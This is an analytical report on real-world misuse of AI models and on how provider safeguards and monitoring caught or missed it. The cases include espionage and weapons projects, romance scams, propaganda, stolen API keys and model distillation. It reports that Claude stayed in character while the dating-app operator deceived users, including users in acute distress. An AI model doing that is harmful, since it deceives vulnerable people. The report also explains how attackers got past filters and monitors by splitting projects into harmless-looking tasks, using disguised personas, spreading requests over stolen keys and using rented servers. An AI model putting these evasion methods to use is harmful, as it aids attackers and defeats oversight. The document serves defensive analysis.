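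Amazon could see all this because the attacker had left plans, stolen passwords and source code on a public server. In one case the attacker gave an AI service a complete map of a victim's network, with working passwords, and asked how to get into the remaining systems. A real security tester might conceivably ask for the same thing. Amazon doesn't name the AI services, so outsiders can't tell whose safeguards failed or whether either provider noticed the misuse.

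In both cases, outsiders learned what had happened because the attacker was careless with files. If those files had stayed private, only the AI company could have connected the break-ins with its model.

### What Google and OpenAI have reported

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a group that used a similar disguise, telling Gemini to act as a senior security auditor and then using it to look for flaws in internet routers and other devices. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test ways of exploiting them. Google says it disables malicious accounts, but it doesn't say how many victims these groups reached with Gemini's help.

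One of its cases is a malicious Android program called PROMPTSPY, which contacts Gemini while running on the victim's phone. It sends a description of the screen, and Gemini works out where to tap or swipe. A single request reveals little, because an app for disabled users might also ask about the layout of buttons. Google disabled the assets connected with the program and says it found no infected apps in its official store.

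Google also found criminals preparing to use a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, in a mass attack on a popular administration tool. Google was highly confident from the style of the code that an AI model had helped to find and exploit the flaw, though it didn't believe the model was Gemini. It worked with the maker to deal with the flaw, and thinks it may have prevented the attack. This outcome was better than in any of the campaigns above, but it came from ordinary security research, and the safeguards of the model the criminals used aren't known to have helped.

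By September, Google was warning that criminals and states increasingly used AI to automate their attacks (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). In November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) described a shift to autonomous attacks.

OpenAI's published hacking cases involve more modest help. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the company banned accounts apparently linked to Russian-speaking criminals who were refining malware with ChatGPT. It also banned accounts whose users appeared to serve Chinese intelligence and had targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry, among others. These users used the model for phishing and scripting, according to OpenAI (2025). The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in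 February, cover scams and influence operations but no network break-ins. Gambit described ChatGPT's part in the Mexican case that same month, so the omission is weak evidence about how often hackers were using OpenAI's models.

### The Russian and Changsha campaigns

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported two more espionage campaigns whose operators had made Claude part of their routine work. Anthropic doesn't say what percentage of the work Claude did, how long either campaign lasted, or how it found them.

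Anthropic calls the first actor GTG-20006 and links it to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group associated with the Russian state. Anthropic identified more than 20 target organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies and drone makers. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the campaign "hit" them all, but Anthropic's count includes organisations that appeared only in the attackers' plans or scouting.

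Even so, the attackers stole hundreds of gigabytes of data. They took email from at least eight organisations, more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa, and a complete software kit for a drone's vision system, which they spent several days taking apart. They also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, to reach guests connected with Ukraine.

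Claude set up phishing sites, ran commands inside victims' networks and sorted what the attackers stole. It also maintained their malware. AI agents checked whether security products detected a malicious program and, if so, rewrote it until it went undetected. Attackers normally have to develop a new program once defenders can detect the old one, and automatic rewriting saves them much of that time and expense. People still made the individual targeting decisions, but some jobs, such as renewing stolen access and copying victims' files, ran automatically on a schedule.

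Anthropic describes the other actor, GTG-10007, as a group of Chinese speakers probably living in Changsha, Hunan province. Two were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group targeted roughly fifty organisations worldwide, including government agencies. It took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education company and reached a retailer's live systems.

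This group came closest to leaving Claude to work by itself. A lead agent divided jobs among many others, and saved notes let each session continue where the last had stopped. Thirteen agents collected public military and government material on a schedule. Another workflow searched network device software for unknown flaws, tested exploits on the group's own copies, and produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. None of this work involves a victim until someone uses the results, so a safeguard that looks for signs of a break-in would have little to detect.

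Anthropic says the operators confined their hands-on break-ins to victims inside China, but it also says they retrieved names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. They may have done this through the automated part of the operation, but Anthropic doesn't explain. It banned the accounts and added monitoring to find related activity. For GTG-20006, it mentions only the steps it took in all its cases, which were to disrupt the activity, strengthen safeguards and share intelligence.

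### What 832 banned accounts did

Companies describe the individual campaigns they think are worth describing. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines a wider sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches each account's behaviour to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques, and records 13,873 observations across 482 techniques.

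Most users wanted help with preparation. About two thirds developed malware, and 84% used Claude for evasion, such as making malicious code harder to detect. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement (moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network). The median account used 16 techniques, and 80% of users worked through Claude Code.

The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding together the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. They did not multiply these because someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would then score zero. The score therefore measures how worrying a case is, which may differ a lot from the damage it did.

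High-risk users stood out by asking for hands-on help inside networks they had already entered. Those who used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Technical skill and the number of techniques each accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in risk, and whether people used the chat app, the API or a coding agent made no measurable difference. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk users. Guru and colleagues attribute this to the way the group used an agent to chain the techniques together.

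Some of this pattern may come from the scoring. The researchers say that activities such as lateral movement carry the highest risk weight in their system, so users who did them would tend to score higher. The finding of a weak link with technical skill is more reliable, because the researchers removed skill from the score before testing for the link.

The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. The researchers accept that better detection may have contributed. The way accounts were selected may also have contributed, because the study included only accounts that Anthropic had enough detail about, and hands-on attacks probably leave more detail. Still, requests for help exploring victims' accounts and automating data theft became more common, while requests for help building tools became rarer, which is consistent with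 the trend in the campaigns described above.

Anthropic used the results to retrain its classifiers and look for signs of agents acting over many steps. On its most capable models, it now blocks some requests in real time, including those for ransomware or mass data theft. Work that could help either attackers or defenders goes through the company's vetting scheme for security professionals. This partly makes up for the model's inability to check a tester's contract.

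### How much harm came before the bans

Anthropic says it disrupted all four of the hacking campaigns it reported. It banned accounts in each, which presumably spared some later victims, but the attackers had already stolen data in every case. Anthropic also says it stopped several influence operations before they found an audience. A network of fake news sites needs time to attract readers, whereas data theft does harm as soon as the data is copied.

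GTG-1002 broke into only a handful of its roughly 30 targets, but this isn't clear evidence that the safeguards worked. The other attempts may have failed because the targets had good defences or because Claude made mistakes. Where the group did break in, Anthropic found signs that it had passed lasting access to other teams. Closing the group's Claude accounts wouldn't remove those teams from the victims' networks, though Anthropic's warnings to affected organisations may have helped the organisations remove them.

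Attacks are also getting faster. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, used Claude in a break-in that went from one stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Over several days, investigators can work out what the attackers took and who else needs a warning, but only an automatic block would be fast enough to protect the first victim. Some attackers use stolen API keys, so a ban may first affect an innocent customer.

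Anthropic's real-time blocks are meant to do that, and the early results look good. Up to August 2026, the company found no malicious hacking on its Fable and Mythos models, which carry its strictest cyber safeguards. However, Fable had been open to the public only since June, and the attackers had little reason yet to try hard to get past the stricter filters because they were managing well enough with Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

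## Harmful projects made of ordinary-looking requests

Hackers who split an attack into small tasks still have to send commands to someone else's network, and a monitor can count those commands. But many other harmful projects need only office work from a model, such as translating text, quoting prices, correcting code and drafting letters. OpenAI's October 2025 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, puts such requests in a "gray zone", because someone who wants a text translated or a website built may be running a shop or a fraud. A safeguard that judges each request alone can't distinguish the shop from the fraud.

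Splitting a harmful project into ordinary-looking requests helps the user get past safeguards. Anthropic investigated an Iranian threat actor who used free Claude accounts to build phishing pages and spying software, and found that the model had refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards were less effective once the user broke the project into harmless-looking web-development jobs and spread them over later, smaller sessions. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for those jobs, which would be more useful because users who keep getting refused will presumably stop asking openly.

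Examining a whole account helps because weak evidence adds up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one account in a million belongs to a weapons programme, and that each of its requests is three times as common among weapons engineers as among other users. After $n$ such requests, if each counts as independent evidence, the odds that the account belongs to a weapons programme are

$$\frac{3^n}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

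One request gives odds of three in a million, too low to act on. Thirteen requests give odds of about 1.6 to 1, or a 61% chance. Real requests overlap, though, so ten questions about the same autopilot add little more evidence than one. And if the engineers spread the thirteen requests over four accounts that nothing links, the odds for each account stay below 1 in 12,000. Account-level monitoring therefore depends heavily on linking sessions and accounts that the user has tried to keep apart.

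The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who signed up with temporary email addresses and used each ChatGPT account for one conversation about one small improvement to the malware before abandoning the account. OpenAI's "scaled cyber abuse detection process" still found the activity, apparently at an early stage. The company doesn't explain the process, but the developer kept pasting code and error messages from the same program into the chat, which would have made the accounts easier to connect.

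### A missile cell in Yemen

The most serious case of this type that Anthropic has published involves a group in northern Yemen, which it labelled GTG-87001. The group was working on three weapons programmes at once. The first was a guided rocket that ran on phone-class computing hardware and was meant to home in on its target in the last phase of flight. The second was a multi-stage ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometres. The third and most ambitious was a family of missiles called R2000, which included a hypersonic glide vehicle, a weapon that manoeuvres towards its target at more than five times the speed of sound.

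The cell used Claude Code in place of human software engineers. Claude adapted an open-source autopilot to the rocket's computer, wrote software to control the vehicle and estimate its position, tuned the settings and ran flight simulations. The engineers managed several copies of Claude like a small team, with one writing code, one doing research and one reviewing the code.

Most of these jobs are routine on their own. Hobbyists fit open-source autopilots to drones, and any aircraft that flies itself needs software to work out where it is. The cell hid what its software was for and split the work so that no single session revealed the aim. Anthropic's safeguards still blocked many of the requests, but not all. The company has not published the numbers or a list of what got through.

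Blocking many requests may only delay a project like this, because an engineer who gets a refusal can rephrase the request or write that piece by hand. The blocks would be much more useful if they led someone to review the account. Anthropic says it found the cell through internal investigations into suspected weapons development, but doesn't say whether blocked requests prompted those investigations.

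The cell test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the engineers were using Claude again to try to work out why. Anthropic has no evidence that they ever fielded a working weapon, but little of the credit for that belongs to the safeguards. The cell had done a good part of the work before it was detected, and it still had access to Claude after launching the rocket.

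Anthropic then banned the accounts it had linked to the cell and shared information with public and private partners. By then the engineers had built a simulation toolkit that works offline, without Claude or engineering software such as MATLAB. The bans cut off further help with the code, but the cell still had the toolkit.

### Other weapons work and a Russian buyer

Anthropic published this case with five other weapons cases, three from China and two from Russia. One Chinese user drafted a specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes. Another gathered public information on microwave weapons and their suppliers. A third built about 16 software modules for jamming radars and suppressing air defences. Midway through the project, this user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and major air bases. Before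 that change, a reviewer might have taken at least some of the radar physics for academic work.

A group of Russian freelancers wrote software for a swarm of explosive drones designed to choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the group. Eight were used only for ordinary freelance work, so the group's typical activity would have looked harmless to a monitor.

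Anthropic credits its internal investigations with finding all four projects that developed weapons. It has since launched classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development, which should catch more explicit requests. The classifiers will probably be less effective against disguised requests, because a request to fix a position estimator looks much the same whether the aircraft carries a camera or a warhead.

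The other Russian case, GTG-27006, involved purchasing rather than engineering. A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to buy goods with both civilian and military uses, likely for Russian government and defence customers. The goods included German-made magnetometers (instruments that measure magnetic fields), several thousand solar-cell wafers of the type used in space, and oxygen systems for aircrew. Claude found intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong, drafted requests for quotations in three languages, and wrote formal tender documents. It also worked with software that operated a web browser to collect prices for roughly 40 items per tender.

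Anthropic says such procurement is hard to detect because the requests "seem individually mundane". That is true of the price lists and supplier searches, but hard to accept for everything else in the account. The manager also had Claude write briefings for a director. These openly described the scheme as a way around European trade controls, cited the controls that applied, and proposed shipping through a "sanctions-neutral jurisdiction". Any one of them would have been enough for a filter to detect the scheme without other context. Either no safeguard covered sanctions evasion well enough to flag the briefings, or one flagged them and nobody acted quickly. The published account doesn't make clear which.

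### Fraud, propaganda and harassment

OpenAI's investigators have found the same contrast between bland requests and revealing paperwork. In February 2026 OpenAI reported on "Date Bait", its name for a romance scam very likely run from Cambodia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating agency and aimed them at Indonesian men interested in golf and yachts. A chatbot built on OpenAI's API posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to Telegram, a messaging app. There, staff used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed each victim for larger and larger payments. Once the scammers had got as much money as they could from a victim, they blocked him.

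OpenAI estimates that the network was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers' messages suggested that they made thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this. The company doesn't explain how it detected the scammers, though they had hidden very little. They used the model to prepare daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value, the sum they hoped to extract at the end, and some users gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice.

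Filtering for scam messages would work much less well than reviewing such an account as a whole. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them. Someone who pastes in a suspicious text to ask whether it is genuine sends the same words as the scammer who wanted it translated, so a strict filter could easily block the victim.

The influence operation that OpenAI called "No Bell" used only one ChatGPT account, probably in Russia. The user used it to write articles and social media posts for readers in sub-Saharan Africa that praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States. One article recommended the president of Angola for the Nobel Peace Prize, and the user told ChatGPT that the aim was to antagonise Donald Trump's team. Many of the articles appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate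 of the University of Bergen. OpenAI could find no credible evidence that he exists.

One of the operation's Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers and three others had almost none, but several African news websites published its articles. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from Meta, Facebook's owner, which could see that pages posing as African news outlets had administrators in Russia. The operation used ChatGPT mostly for opinion writing, which is an ordinary request. The false byline and the fake pages made the operation deceptive, and Meta could see those more easily than OpenAI could.

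In the harassment case, ChatGPT refused in October 2025 to help the user linked to Chinese law enforcement with a plan against the Japanese prime minister. About two weeks later, the same user asked the model to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user also had the model edit regular reports on wider "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese government. According to one of these reports, a single province had 300 operators.

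According to the reports, operators had spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of a living dissident, Jie Lijian, and posed as American immigration officials to frighten another. They also claimed to have filed thousands of false complaints to get X to restrict the account of a third, Hui Bo. OpenAI found that X had restricted the account but couldn't confirm why. OpenAI banned the user but doesn't say how it first noticed them. The refusal worked as intended but didn't stop the operation, and investigators learned the most from a routine request for help with editing.

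Requests for surveillance work can also look ordinary. In 2025 OpenAI banned a user, likely connected to a Chinese government entity, who wanted a proposal for a system to compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by Uyghurs whom the authorities considered high-risk. OpenAI doesn't know whether anyone built it. A single Claude subscriber, likely a consultant in Mali's capital, used the model to design and program a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks for Mali's state intelligence service. The user had the warrant requirement removed from the part that compiles a dossier on any phone number. Anthropic banned the account but acknowledges that the ban did not stop deployment of the platform, which runs on the intelligence service's own computers with a local model.

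These users revealed a lot about their operations through briefings, target lists and progress reports. OpenAI similarly observed in June 2025 that people using fabricated résumés to get remote jobs became more efficient, but also more exposed, by using AI at every step. Monitors may therefore benefit from looking for an operation's internal documents as well as its products. However, this method mainly catches careless offenders, and anyone who reads the threat reports can learn to write those documents elsewhere.

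### When the work is spread over several companies

By October 2025, OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks. The threat actors mostly added AI to methods they already used, and they increasingly used more than one company's models. The "No Bell" user, for example, asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini.

If an operation has added AI to an old method, a ban removes the AI and leaves the rest. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts behind "Nine—emdash Line", a probably Chinese operation that attacked the Philippine president and Hong Kong democracy activists. Part of its network on X continued afterwards, and the Philippine news site Philstar discovered it independently. Old methods also give other companies a chance to notice an operation. WhatsApp supplied the lead for another Cambodian scam network, which may have been in contact with hundreds of targets, according to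 OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

A Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps went furthest in dividing its work among AI providers. It advertised the apps as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 users and handled about 2.36 million messages. The studio also paid real people to make video calls, and another developer's small model suggested replies for them to send. An image-editing model made the profile pictures.

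Each provider saw a plausible product. Anthropic says that Claude's instructions read like those of an ordinary companion app, and that no exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money. This account slightly understates the warning signs, because the instructions told the characters never to disclose that they were automated. In a few sampled conversations, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but the model still stayed in character. The company that supplied the profile pictures had much less evidence of the deception.

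Anthropic told the other providers. If it had only banned the studio, they would have had no reason to stop serving it, and the studio would have needed to replace only one model to continue. An influence operation that OpenAI disrupted in 2024 and called "A2Z" may have continued in a similar way. OpenAI says it recognised the same actor from the details of a public report that Anthropic published in 2025 about an operation run through Claude. It isn't clear whether the actor moved to Claude after the ban or had used both models all along, but in either case a public report was a slow way to warn OpenAI.

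Sharing account details privately would be faster, but a person wrongly banned by one company could then be shut out of every other service too. Sharing also would not prevent misuse of open-weight models. The Chinese harassment teams reportedly experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines, and the user who planned strikes on Taiwan's air defences ran a private model alongside Claude.

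### What low reach is evidence of

OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. Most score low, and the campaigns in its June 2025 report all fell between Category 1 and the low end of Category 3. One can argue that these scores show the safeguards work, since banning a campaign early denies it the time to find an audience. OpenAI believed that one Chinese operation in that report, "Sneer Review", was in its infancy when OpenAI banned it. CyberScoop calls engagement by outsiders an "imperfect but important indicator" of an operation's impact, which seems right.

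The impact of misuse depends on much more than whether a safeguard fails. In an operation linked to the Russian network Rybar, a user had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X. The safeguard had failed to the same extent for all six, but the most viewed got over 150,000 views and the least viewed got 57. The first came from an account with more than 600,000 followers and the second from one with 827.

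The model refused to help with the campaign against the Japanese prime minister. OpenAI found YouTube videos from the campaign with no more than four views, and the most popular image it found on the art site Pixiv had 108. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on a dissident but produced comments and cartoons blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. Those posts also got little or no engagement. If campaigns do about equally badly with and without the model's help, their failure is weak evidence about how well its safeguards work.

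High reach is also a poor measure of how badly a safeguard failed. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign in Latin America called "Dark Clark". It was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted that it placed in Category 5, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Yet the operators had used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports for a superior. They also used it to create fake leaked documents, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). Much of what their fake research centre published was original work by local employees who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

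The reply to the low-reach argument is therefore stronger, at least on whether a safeguard worked. Reach also doesn't measure harms that need no audience. A fake obituary can frighten a dissident's family even if few strangers see it, and a scam can ruin one person. Some operations spend their early months building something to use later. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* examines the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community that a group of Russian ChatGPT accounts promoted. OpenAI placed that campaign at the low end of Category 3, but the analysis describes the credible-looking institution behind it as more notable than its modest audience. The institute was still publishing on its website after OpenAI banned the accounts.

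Company reports would be more informative if they included how long each user had access after the first harmful request, how much of the project the model completed, and whether the project continued after the ban. Companies sometimes disclose whether the project continued, as Anthropic did for Mali and Yemen, but they rarely publish the other two details.

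## Stolen keys, false identities and banned users who return

Bans and account-level monitoring work only if the company can tell who is using an account, and that person may not be its owner.

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a lawsuit over stolen API keys, describes how Microsoft detects abuse of Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells access to OpenAI's models. Classifiers label requests and answers, algorithms analyze how often and how seriously a customer breaks the rules, and staff may review what the system flags. Microsoft then emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain. If a thief is using the customer's key, the algorithms analyze the thief's requests together with the customer's, and Microsoft sends the warning to the victim.

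Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor alerts staff when 5% of an account's requests are harmful. A thief who sends 300 requests a day from a private account, 100 of them harmful, would trigger an alert. If the thief instead used a key stolen from a company that sends 20,000 harmless requests a day, the same 100 would make up only about 0.5% of the account's requests and would not trigger one. Counting harmful requests instead of measuring their share would be less useful than it seems, because a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests would produce 200 false flags a day from the company's own traffic.

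According to Anthropic, a thief can sell a stolen key, use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, and conceal their own identity, because the provider attributes the activity to the owner.

### Storm-2139

In late July 2024 Microsoft noticed that someone was using customers' keys to generate prohibited content. It investigated and found that the keys were stolen, and that December it sued ten unidentified people. In February 2025 Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, as members of a network the company called Storm-2139. What follows is Microsoft's side of a civil case.

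Some members of the network wrote the tools, and others ran the service and sold access to it, often at several price levels. Customers typed a description into a simple page, and the software used a stolen key to get past Azure's login and submit it. The software tried to stop Azure from rewriting prompts to make them safer, and it reported which prompts the content filter had rejected so customers could learn what would get through. Customers got past the filter and made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

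Microsoft says that members of the network collected exposed keys from public sources, but acknowledges in its complaint that it doesn't know how they got all of them. Microsoft first noticed the misuse because of the content people were generating. Three of the alleged users had gained access but apparently generated nothing that broke the content rules, and a network of only such users would have been much harder to find.

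A court order let Microsoft seize a website that the network relied on. Suspected members then emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another, and people in the network's channels posted the lawyers' personal details. Microsoft also replaced 379 compromised keys, which made the stolen ones useless, and told the affected customers. The only evidence Microsoft offers for its claim of a "powerful deterrent impact" is the quarrelling that followed the lawsuit. By 2026 Anthropic was describing an established trade in which brokers supply stolen keys to resellers, who use each one until it stops working.

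Providers are partly responsible because of how they set up access. Microsoft advises customers with live products to use logins tied to a person or role, or else to replace their keys regularly. But keys are the default for most Azure services, so customers who keep it get the weaker protection.

### The trade in keys

Most stolen keys come from customers who left them somewhere public, such as shared code or a phone app. One affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys.

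In spring 2026 a lone French-speaking hacktivist, whom Anthropic labelled GTG-50029, ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist had written a program that searched public software packages for keys and tested each one. The program then rotated requests among the working keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' traffic. In the invented example above, spreading the thief's requests over ten such keys would cut the harmful share on each to about 0.05%.

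ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI keys from companies they had already broken into and switched to using them for their own work. They used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic doesn't say whether it or the key's owner noticed first. Three weeks is a long time for either to miss hacking on a business account, especially as the owner was being billed for the attacks.

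GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, advertised cheap access to Claude, but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and installed a program that stole their real Anthropic logins. The group then sold the logins to other resellers. In a similar scheme, the program stayed on the victim's device and collected each new login after the old one stopped working, so resetting an account doesn't help much until someone removes the program.

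The most ambitious thief was GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel booking and financial platforms. The actor planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, which exposed the vendor's keys for several providers, and then tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The actor was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model from Anthropic, but more than a dozen routes to it failed.

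Anthropic stresses that the thieves took these keys from customers and never broke into its own systems. That matters for judging who was careless, and it means the thieves could use the models but not steal them. The safeguard failure is just as serious, because a customer's key gives access to the same models as a key taken from Anthropic would, and Anthropic's computers answered the hacktivist's requests for a month.

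### Blocked countries and returning users

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran. Its country check depends largely on where a connection appears to come from, so someone in those countries can get past it by renting a server in the United States. The avian influenza researcher did this, and the Russian freelancers who programmed a drone swarm also connected through rented servers.

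Three Iranian propaganda operations used software to disguise their location and registered with foreign phone numbers, but they repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what their jobs were. Anthropic identified the institutions partly from those remarks and from the official footers on their documents. A company can use such clues only if it can read what users write.

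The covert platform for life scientists took advantage of this by using a service with zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store what customers write. Alongside the bans of May 2026, Anthropic and its partners took down the relays that had got the platform's traffic past the country check. The platform's customers still reached Claude through partners with zero-retention arrangements. Within weeks, the operator was using ordinary subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform.

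Some operators routinely replace their accounts. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce false political news for rural voters. Anthropic expects this operator to try again and has built detection based on the operation's behavior. Its program always requested 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image prompts, a pattern that would identify the operation under any account name. The operator could quickly change those numbers, so a detector needs to rely on behavior that is harder to change.

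Other companies can also recognise a returning user. OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offenders on its own platform, which led Anthropic to discover a campaign in Kenya that was producing fake grassroots posts in batches of 50.

### Copying models through false accounts

The largest known use of false accounts is distillation, which means training one AI model on the answers of another. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. But Anthropic objects when a competitor uses fraudulent accounts to collect millions of Claude's answers, in violation of Anthropic's terms and country restrictions.

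Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The companies bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

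By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese labs and reporting far larger numbers, with counts for five of the labs. The counts cover periods of different lengths, so the last column gives a rough daily average.

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
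| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

In June, Anthropic told US senators in a letter that Alibaba's AI lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). The count Anthropic published in September, for an overlapping period, was five times as high. The traffic may have surged after the letter, or Anthropic may have traced more of it to Alibaba later. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group.

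The number of requests per account can be low. Over ten days, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, which is fewer than six per account per day. No sensible limit on a single account would catch that. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign averaged around 850 requests per account per day, which is easier to notice but still normal for busy software. Anthropic therefore has to link the accounts to each other, and in DeepSeek's case it did so partly through shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

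Moonshot's requests to Claude came from its own customers, who thought they were using its Kimi model. Moonshot secretly passed their questions to Claude and showed them Claude's answers. Anthropic says DeepSeek did the same with some of its users. One user, probably connected with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of a person to what they believed was Kimi and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The request reached Claude through an account registered under a false name.

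Anthropic argues that copying Claude is dangerous as well as unfair, because Claude's safeguards don't transfer to the new model. That is plausible, since whoever trains the copy decides what it will refuse. Anthropic also says that in its own research, a distilled model gained dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied answers contained little on those subjects. Its September report gives no figures for this, and the company has an obvious commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models.

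### What the accused say

In July 2026 the White House also accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's technology (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). Researchers quickly objected that the White House had produced no evidence, and some pointed to technical innovations in Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3 (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026).

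In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation on the industry's behalf and described distillation as common in both China and the United States. According to the German broadcaster DW, the ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and accused Washington of a double standard.

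Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, covered Anthropic's June letter. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Tian is a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, which was on Anthropic's September list of copiers.

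Anthropic's complaint concerns fake identities and stolen payment cards as well as distillation, so the reply that everyone distils answers only part of it. It is fairer to ask for evidence, because outsiders can't check which company was behind an account, although Anthropic's September report gives dates, volumes and descriptions of how each lab worked. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions. This lends some support to Anthropic's complaint, though OpenAI competes with the same labs.

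The White House said that Moonshot had copied Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic describes Moonshot sending the vast majority of its relayed requests to the weaker Opus models. The attempt on Fable that Anthropic describes was by Zhipu. Proof that a lab used false accounts also wouldn't establish how much of its progress came from them. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that Moonshot's Kimi owed much of its success to talent, infrastructure and resources.

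### Checking who the user is

After the February cases, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most. Later counts were much higher. Better detection probably explains some of the increase, but the new checks didn't stop the labs from getting accounts.

Anthropic can now require users to prove their identity when it sees signs of resale or a connection from a blocked country, and it bans those who fail. This should make false accounts more expensive. Suppose a false account costs $2 without an identity check and $100 with a convincing false identity. Replacing Moonshot's 5,380 accounts would then cost about $540,000 instead of $11,000. A small reseller couldn't afford that, but a large AI lab could, and the extra $98 would hardly deter a scammer who needs only one account.

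Someone using a stolen key avoids identity checks because the key's owner has already passed them. Stricter checks on new accounts will therefore probably make stolen keys more valuable. Criminals can also trick other people into passing the checks for them. GTG-50020 sent people to fake verification pages, where they proved their identity to a real service, and then took over the verified sessions.

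Changes to the model have clearly worked at least once. When Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, Fable's safeguards against dangerous hacking requests foiled the attempt without Anthropic needing to know who was asking. Zhipu's employees then continued the copying with Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

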